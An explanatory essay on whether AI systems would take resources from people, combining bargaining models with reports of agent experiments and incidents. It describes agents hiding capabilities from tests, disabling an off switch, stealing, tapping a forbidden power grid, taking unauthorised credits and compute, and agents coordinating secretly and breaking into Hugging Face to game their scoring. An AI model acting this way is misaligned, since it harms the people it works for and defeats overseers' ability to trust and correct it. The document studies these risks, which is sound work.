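The AIs might also agree on a law that protected only AIs. Human governments have often upheld property rights for one group while taking land from another, without causing a war among the people they protected. So law would protect humans only if the AIs found it hard to exclude them.

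### Would an independent AI have any reason to harm people?

In a 2024 essay, Matthew Barnett pointed out that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. It wouldn't need to force anyone to work, and it could satisfy people's material wants with few resources.

Mohseni accepts much of this. If an AI can get what it wants without taking anything people have, people lose nothing if there is no deal. But an AI with an insatiable goal would still want their land and energy, and could get both without violence by outbidding them. So Barnett's argument is much stronger for an AI with a satiable goal.

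Even then, people might want to be able to correct the AI as well as live comfortably. For that, it has to care about them enough to accept correction. Mohseni finds that the AI needs to care more when oversight works better, because people are then more likely to change what it does. An AI with a modest goal might therefore leave people their homes and farms but take away their ability to correct it.

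### Why a deal can fail when both sides would gain

Conflict destroys resources, so both sides would usually prefer some division of them to fighting. Suppose 100 units are at stake, the AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning all of them, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting. On average, a fight would leave the AI with 50 units and people with 30. Both would do better with any deal that gives the AI between 50 and 70 units and people the rest.

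The sides might still fight because one of them has misjudged the other. If people think the AI has only a 30 per cent chance of winning, they expect 60 units from a fight and won't offer it more than 40. The AI knows it can expect 50 from a fight, so it refuses. It could tell them how strong it is, but a weaker AI would claim the same strength. It could prove its strength by shutting down the electricity grid for an hour, but people might then fix the weakness in the grid that it had used.

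In other situations, an AI would want to look weak. Mohseni considers a case where people would stop a highly capable AI if they knew how capable it was. If such AIs aren't too common and hiding is easy enough, all of them hide their abilities, whether or not they are aligned, so people learn nothing about an AI's goals from the fact that it hid. For instance, if being allowed to continue is worth 100 units to an AI, tests catch hidden abilities 30 per cent of the time, and hiding takes 5 units, the AI gains 65 units on average by hiding.

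A deal can also fail when both sides know each other's strength. According to Mohseni, the political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that a side that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms. The weakening side may then prefer to fight while it still has a chance of winning.

In the following example, 100 units are at stake in each of two years. The AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning a fight this year and a 90 per cent chance next year. The winner of a fight gets everything from then on, and each side loses 10 units by fighting.

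| What happens | Humans get | AI gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They fight this year | 130 on average | 50 on average |
| The AI gives humans everything this year, and they bargain again next year | At most 120 | At least 80 |
| A binding agreement gives humans 70 units each year | 140 | 60 |

Next year, the AI could get 80 units on average by fighting, so it won't accept less. People therefore do better by fighting now, even if the AI offers them everything it has this year. Both sides would prefer the binding agreement, but it would require something to force the AI to keep its word once it was stronger.

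Goldstein argues that hidden strength and unenforceable promises are both unusually likely to cause trouble between humans and AI. This seems right, because a new version of an AI could be much stronger than the last, and people would have little experience of what it could do.

Making an AI care more about people doesn't necessarily help at first. In one of Mohseni's examples, people can stop AI development and keep the deal they already have. When the AI is indifferent to them, they stop in 65 per cent of cases, even though a better deal was possible for both sides. When it gives them a weight of 0.8, this rises to 86 per cent. A more caring AI gives them a better deal now, so they have more to lose by continuing. The problem disappears only when the AI cares almost entirely about them.

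An agreement that could bind the AI later would solve the problem, but the AI might eventually find a way around it. Mohseni recommends making such agreements while people still have some power over the AI, because any later agreement will reflect the AI's greater strength.

### When unpredictable people deter an AI

Uncertainty about how people would respond can discourage an AI from taking their resources. If it would gain 5 units by taking a reservoir, but there is a 10 per cent chance that people would respond with an attack that makes it lose 100 units, it should leave the reservoir alone, because the expected loss of 10 units is greater than the gain.

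But this works only if people are less likely to attack when the AI leaves them alone.

| | Calm neighbours | Erratic neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of attack if the AI takes the reservoir | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of attack if it doesn't | 2% | 8% |
| Extra expected loss from taking it | 8 units | 2 units |
| Does the AI take it for a gain of 5? | No | Yes |
| Would it give 8 units to disarm them first? | No | Yes |

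The erratic neighbours are just as likely as the calm ones to retaliate, but the AI gains little by treating them well. It expects to lose 8 units to them even if it does nothing, and 5 overall if it takes the reservoir. If it used 8 units to disarm them first, it could take the reservoir safely and would lose only 3 overall. With the calm neighbours, it does better to leave the reservoir alone and accept an expected loss of 2. Similarly, an off switch that often goes off by accident gives the AI a reason to disable it, however well the AI behaves.

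## What do AI systems do today when resources are short?

Researchers have tested how language models behave in simulated worlds where food or energy runs short. At each step, a program describes the situation to the model in words, the model replies with an action, and the program works out what happens next. A model used this way is called an agent.

In three simulations from 2025, agents could take supplies from others. Developers have since replaced the models tested with newer ones, so the figures describe the AI systems of 2025.

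### A robot and two humans with limited food

*Survival Games* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trapped a robot controlled by a language model in an isolated town with two humans, one of them its owner. Each started the main experiment with 15 units of food, and no more arrived. A character needed to eat three units a day, lost health for every unit it missed, and died when its health reached zero. According to the text, the humans followed fixed rules, but according to the caption to the main results, OpenAI's GPT-4o made their decisions.

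The prompt, the text describing the situation to the model, contained instructions for the robot to help its owner but always make avoiding death its top priority. It also included robbing and stealing as ways people could get food. Chen and colleagues ran the simulation three times with each model and counted ethical violations, such as theft, deception and spying.

| Model controlling the robot | Violations per run | Days the robot survived | Food left when it died |
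| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.33 | 3.33 | 8.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.67 | 2 | 12.33 |
| o4-mini | 0.33 | 2.33 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 1.33 | 10.33 |

Most of DeepSeek-R1's violations were spying, which could be as mild as watching a human for chances to get extra food from him. No robot stole anything or killed anyone. The last column shows a bigger problem with the experiment. The robots starved because they didn't eat enough, even though, on average, more than half their food was left.

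Chen and colleagues then changed the simulation to feed starving characters automatically if they had food. The robots lived for six or seven days, and none of the four models tested committed any violations, including DeepSeek-R1. But when the researchers added a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, each model committed between 181 and 244 violations. GPT-4o, which had committed none before, committed the most.

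In another test, the robot started with no food, its owner with 10 units and the other human with 100. Each model wrote the robot's first daily plan ten times. DeepSeek-R1's plans contained 36 violations, 17 of them thefts, while o4-mini's contained two thefts and DeepSeek-V3's no violations. Adding an ethical instruction to the prompt eliminated all the violations.

### A forbidden power supply

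In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) gave four copies of the same model the goal of surviving for 13 turns. Each agent used one unit of power a turn and needed 12.5 units in total. It could draw power from a shared battery, receive power from another agent, or tap a city grid that supplied hospitals and homes. Each tap provided 10 units. The prompt called tapping the grid forbidden and "a major ethical violation", but also listed it under "Allowed Actions".

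No agent needed the grid to survive. The agents started with 30 units each in one version of the simulation and 15 each in another, and both amounts were enough. In the third version, they started with 10 each and the battery held another 10, so they could all survive if each drew 2.5 from it. Mohammadi and Yavari ran each version ten times with each of 11 models. The table gives the four agents' combined average number of taps per run for six of those models.

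| Model | Taps when starting with 30 units each | Taps with 15 | Taps with 10 | Agents that survived with 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 92.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 | 100% |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 | 100% |

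Scarcity significantly changed how often five of the 11 models took power from the grid. But some models took far more than they needed even when they had plenty. The o4-mini agents started with more than twice the power they needed and still took about 266 units from the grid. When power was scarcest, the Gemini 2.0 Flash agents took about 360 units to cover a total shortfall of 10.

Judging by the logs, this behavior seems to come from misjudging how much power is needed. In one log, an agent with 16 units at turn 5 described its power as "dangerously low", although it needed only about nine of them to reach the end. A system that makes this mistake could still take a hospital's power, but better arithmetic would fix the mistake. The behavior may look like that of Bostrom's AI, which keeps using resources to make sure it has achieved even a satiable goal like surviving for 13 turns, but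 better arithmetic wouldn't stop that AI.

The agents that left the grid alone didn't manage the battery well either. When power was scarcest, fewer than half of the Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B agents survived, although equal shares of the battery would have saved them all. Across all 11 models, agents rarely gave each other power.

Mohammadi and Yavari also tried simulating guilt in the agents. After an agent tapped the grid, the program added a sentence to its next prompt telling the agent that it felt guilty and had an impulse to put things right. After an agent cooperated, the program added a similar message about satisfaction. When power was scarcest, these messages reduced Gemini 2.0 Flash's taps from 36 to 8.2 per run and Qwen 2.5 72B's from 31.3 to 6.9.

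Describing these feelings in the prompt from the start worked almost as well for Gemini 2.0 Flash (8.5 taps) but much less well for Qwen 2.5 72B (20.8 taps). Some agents responded by planning to tap the grid first and make amends later. Still, adding a few sentences reduced Gemini 2.0 Flash's tapping much more than tripling its starting power did.

### Sharing or attacking on a grid

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, adapted Sugarscape, a simulation from the 1990s in which simple agents compete for resources on a grid, to use large language model agents. These agents used one or two units of energy at each step and gained 50 by reaching an energy source. They could share energy, reproduce for 150 units, or kill another agent and take its energy. The researchers told them in the prompt that an agent without energy would die and that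 agents could "attack and kill" others to get their energy, but didn't tell them to survive.

When energy was plentiful, GPT-4o-mini agents reproduced without being told to. In another experiment limited to 60 agents, GPT-4o agents often shared energy and occasionally attacked. GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly stopped moving once they had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring.

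To test extreme scarcity, Masumori and Ikegami put two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy source. They then added one sentence to the prompt, telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game, and repeated the test.

| Model | Runs with an attack | Runs with an attack when told it was a game | Runs with sharing, default prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
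| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% |

The victims in these trials were other AI agents, so the results don't directly show how the models would treat humans. Masumori and Ikegami argue that GPT-4o attacked less in the game because its aggression elsewhere reflected a genuine survival instinct. Another explanation is that the default prompt reads like the start of a survival story, which GPT-4o continued in the usual way, and the extra sentence made it a different kind of story. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

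The experiment may also have been very small. Masumori and Ikegami don't report how many trials they ran for each model, but all the percentages fit six trials. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six default trials and one of six game trials. Even if the extra sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur about 8 per cent of the time. They also conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in these trials.

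In another test, researchers told agents to collect treasure on the far side of a poison zone and warned them that stepping into it would soon kill them. GPT-4o obeyed in a third of trials, compared with every trial when the route was safe. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always obeyed.

Instrumental convergence predicts that an agent will protect itself so that it can achieve its goal. An agent that gives up its task to stay alive seems to value survival for its own sake, which is closer to how people behave. But GPT-4o might have expected to die before reaching the treasure, which would have made the trip pointless.

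### Simulations from 2026

Later simulations changed the rules and some of the models. In *Survival Arena*, the simulation behind *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), agents die when they run out of food, but the prompt contains no advice about strategy, cooperation or survival, which avoids one weakness of the earlier prompts. However, the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

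*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) treats the overuse of shared energy as a coordination failure, in which agents can exhaust a supply even if none of them wants to deprive the others. It cites earlier experiments with GovSim, a simulation in which most groups of language-model agents failed to preserve a renewable resource, and evidence that better reasoning doesn't reliably make agents cooperate. People who shared a supply with such agents could therefore run short without any agent intending it.

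*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) used a version of GovSim in which five agents shared a fishery and could propose rules and vote on them. When there were enough fish, self-government raised the survival rate of the whole community by 22.5 percentage points. This advantage disappeared when the fishery couldn't support all five.

The agents sometimes sacrificed each other or themselves while expressing ethical concerns. How readily they did so depended on how scarce the fish were and on a single sentence in the prompt. They were much less likely to exile community members if they already had resources.

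In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents use one limited budget for thinking, acting and staying in operation. Every token (a small piece of text) they produce uses up some of that budget. Larger models used more than they gained, even when a token used the same amount for every model. Small models coped unexpectedly well with scarcity. More capable models may therefore need more resources without being better at staying within a budget.

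### Do agents take more than a task needs?

An AI office assistant with access to a company's computers has more realistic opportunities to take resources than an agent in a survival game. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven tasks of this kind. In one, an agent had to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall. It could reduce the service's use of resources and request more money, or move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, it could submit a job to the company's graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, through a higher-quota account that wasn't assigned to it.

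The researchers made eight versions of each task and ran each version three times with each model, for 1,680 runs in total. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 17.3 per cent of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. Three of the seven tasks, including the budget task, accounted for 73 of the 86 cases, and the task with the processors was among the other four.

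Comparing the versions shows what made agents more likely to take the shortcut.

| Change to the task | Change in how often agents took the shortcut |
| --- | --- |
| Block the official route | +15.7 percentage points |
| Permit the shortcut | +6.2 points |
| Make the rules vague | +4.8 points |
| Describe success as critical | No change |
| Add an existential threat to a critical task | −0.5 points |

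Agents took the permitted shortcut 7.6 percentage points less often when it was useless than when it was useful. They therefore responded to whether it helped with the task, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. But making success sound more important didn't make them take the shortcut more often, so these agents didn't behave like maximisers that always weigh higher stakes against the rules.

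In the benchmark's budget task, an agent using GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and the official route was blocked. It broke a rule by transferring credits from another team, but it took only the 500 it needed. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. The benchmark didn't test whether an agent would stockpile credits or computing power for later use, which we would expect it to do if the argument about insatiable goals were right.

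Simple safeguards also reduced how often agents took the shortcut. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models and the three tasks that had produced the most cases, agents took it in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. Either a reminder of the policy or an approved way to report being stuck reduced this to four. An acceptable alternative to taking resources may therefore help even if the agent's goal stays the same.

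Training can change such behaviour in either direction. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) followed a small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its later training, which included reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. At each of 16 stages, they gave the model the same 76 prompts on topics such as evading shutdown, hacking computers and copying itself. Another AI judged whether the model's answers showed instrumental reasoning.

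The share of answers that did so was 25 per cent before the reinforcement learning and an intermediate training stage. It rose to 46.1 per cent early in the reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8 per cent by the end. This is evidence against a steady rise with training, at least in this model. The exact rates are less certain, because a second AI judge agreed with the first on only about 69 per cent of answers on average, and on 55 per cent at the peak. The prompts tested only what the model wrote, so we can't tell what it would have done with access to real computers.

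### Incidents outside the simulations

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had not asked them to do this. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI and two outside research organisations published their findings on the same day in August.

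One of the organisations was METR, which evaluates AI systems. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days of work at OpenAI by two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. The agents had coordinated over several days on a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents used the board, although each was supposed to work separately. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on the test, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it.

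About 700 agents took part in the attack. Early reports, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, said the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR instead found that they did so to understand how the scoring program worked.

The finding fits Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument that an AI trained to get a high score could try to control how it is scored. It gives less support to the idea that the agents wanted computers or money for their own sake, or were gathering resources for later. Like the o1 model that restarted a broken test, the agents used somebody else's systems to get a result on a particular task, but this time the systems belonged to another company, which suffered a real attack.

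People disagree about how much to infer from the incident. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called it "a major warning shot" that might be the last. A commenter suggested that the agents might simply have been trying very hard to complete their task, and that communicating secretly and influencing the evaluator helped them do it. But the theory of instrumental convergence describes exactly that kind of behavior, in which an agent takes something because it helps with a task.

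*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, an online discussion of the findings, quotes an agent that decided another agent's activity was malicious and refused to take part. A commenter there criticised OpenAI for restricting the investigators' access and called for the kind of independence that accident investigators have. METR states that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI removed no information that was important to METR's conclusions.

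The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of similar incidents across all the major AI companies. Engineers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, describe the same problem in the computer environments where their agents train. Their paper, *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), discusses agents that undermined their tasks or disrupted those environments, and the access controls the engineers use in response.

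An agent in training at a team linked to Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, allegedly mined cryptocurrency on the team's hardware. The agent was reportedly ROME. *Let It Flow* (2025) explains that the team trained ROME by having it carry out tasks in many isolated environments. The mining claim calls for caution because people who break into servers often use them for mining. Investigators would need to rule out an outside attacker and find out whether the agent had a use for the money or had stumbled on mining while trying out commands.

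If the claim is true, the mining would fit the theory more closely than the Hugging Face incident does, because cryptocurrency can pay for many things and an ordinary programming task doesn't require any. But one episode of mining wouldn't show that the agent had a lasting goal of getting rich.

### Are the models acting a part?

Language models learn from many stories about people fighting over food and machines fighting for survival. If a prompt resembles such a story, the model may simply continue it. This would explain why one sentence about a game could change GPT-4o's behaviour so much. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also cite an analysis which found that unclear instructions could explain much of models' resistance to shutdown in earlier experiments.

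To try to avoid these problems, the researchers used ordinary work tasks in their own tests and checked what the agents did rather than what they wrote. Only 11 of the 1,680 transcripts clearly showed that a model suspected a test, though models in other transcripts may have suspected one without writing it down. Agents still took forbidden shortcuts, so role-play in survival stories can't easily explain all such behaviour.

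*Survive at All Costs* (2026) connects the two explanations. It links risky behaviour under threat to a self-preservation "persona", a character trait that researchers can associate with a pattern of activity inside the model. They might be able to use this pattern to detect and reduce the behaviour. On this view, a model could be playing a character and still have a real tendency to act like that character.

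What the model is likely to do elsewhere depends heavily on whether it is playing a role. A model that attacks only in survival stories is unlikely to attack while doing someone's accounts. But if it has access to a real power grid and responds to its situation as if it were a survival story, people could lose their electricity even though it was playing a role.

### Which parts of the theory do these results test?

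The people who depended on the grid in Mohammadi and Yavari's simulation gave the agents nothing and couldn't retaliate. An agent therefore had no contribution from them to lose by refusing to share, and it lost little by taking the power except the turns it spent. If an agent left the grid alone, it was probably because it had some concern for people or was following the rule in its prompt.

Claude 3.5 Haiku usually took no electricity from the grid, even when most of its copies ran out of power. An indifferent AI that only wanted to survive would have taken it. This supports Heylighen's view that current models take people into account to some extent, although Gemini 2.0 Flash's results show that developers can't rely on them to do so. The simulation doesn't distinguish concern for people from obedience to the rule against tapping the grid. Researchers could test this by removing the rule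 but keeping the information about hospitals.

In the workplace tests, agents took another team's credits more often when they needed the credits to finish, and they rarely took a shortcut that was permitted but useless. This supports a modest version of the claim that AI would want resources because they help with its goals. It doesn't show that agents would want unlimited amounts.

Neither these tests nor the three simulations from 2025 separated the effect of the harm humans might do from the effect of uncertainty about what they would do. An experiment could separate them by making some people less predictable than others while keeping the average harm the same. If an agent acted against the less predictable people more often, that would be evidence that unpredictability itself influenced its behavior.

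None of the experiments tested an AI that could do without humans. The models ran on computers that people built, powered and repaired, whatever situation the prompts described. Researchers could simulate growing independence with a version of the hydroelectric dam example in which robots gradually take over the repairs. If the agent left people their electricity only while it needed their repairs, it would be behaving as Mohseni's model predicts for an indifferent AI. But the agent would still be responding to a description of independence, and a system that really could run and repair its own power station might behave differently.
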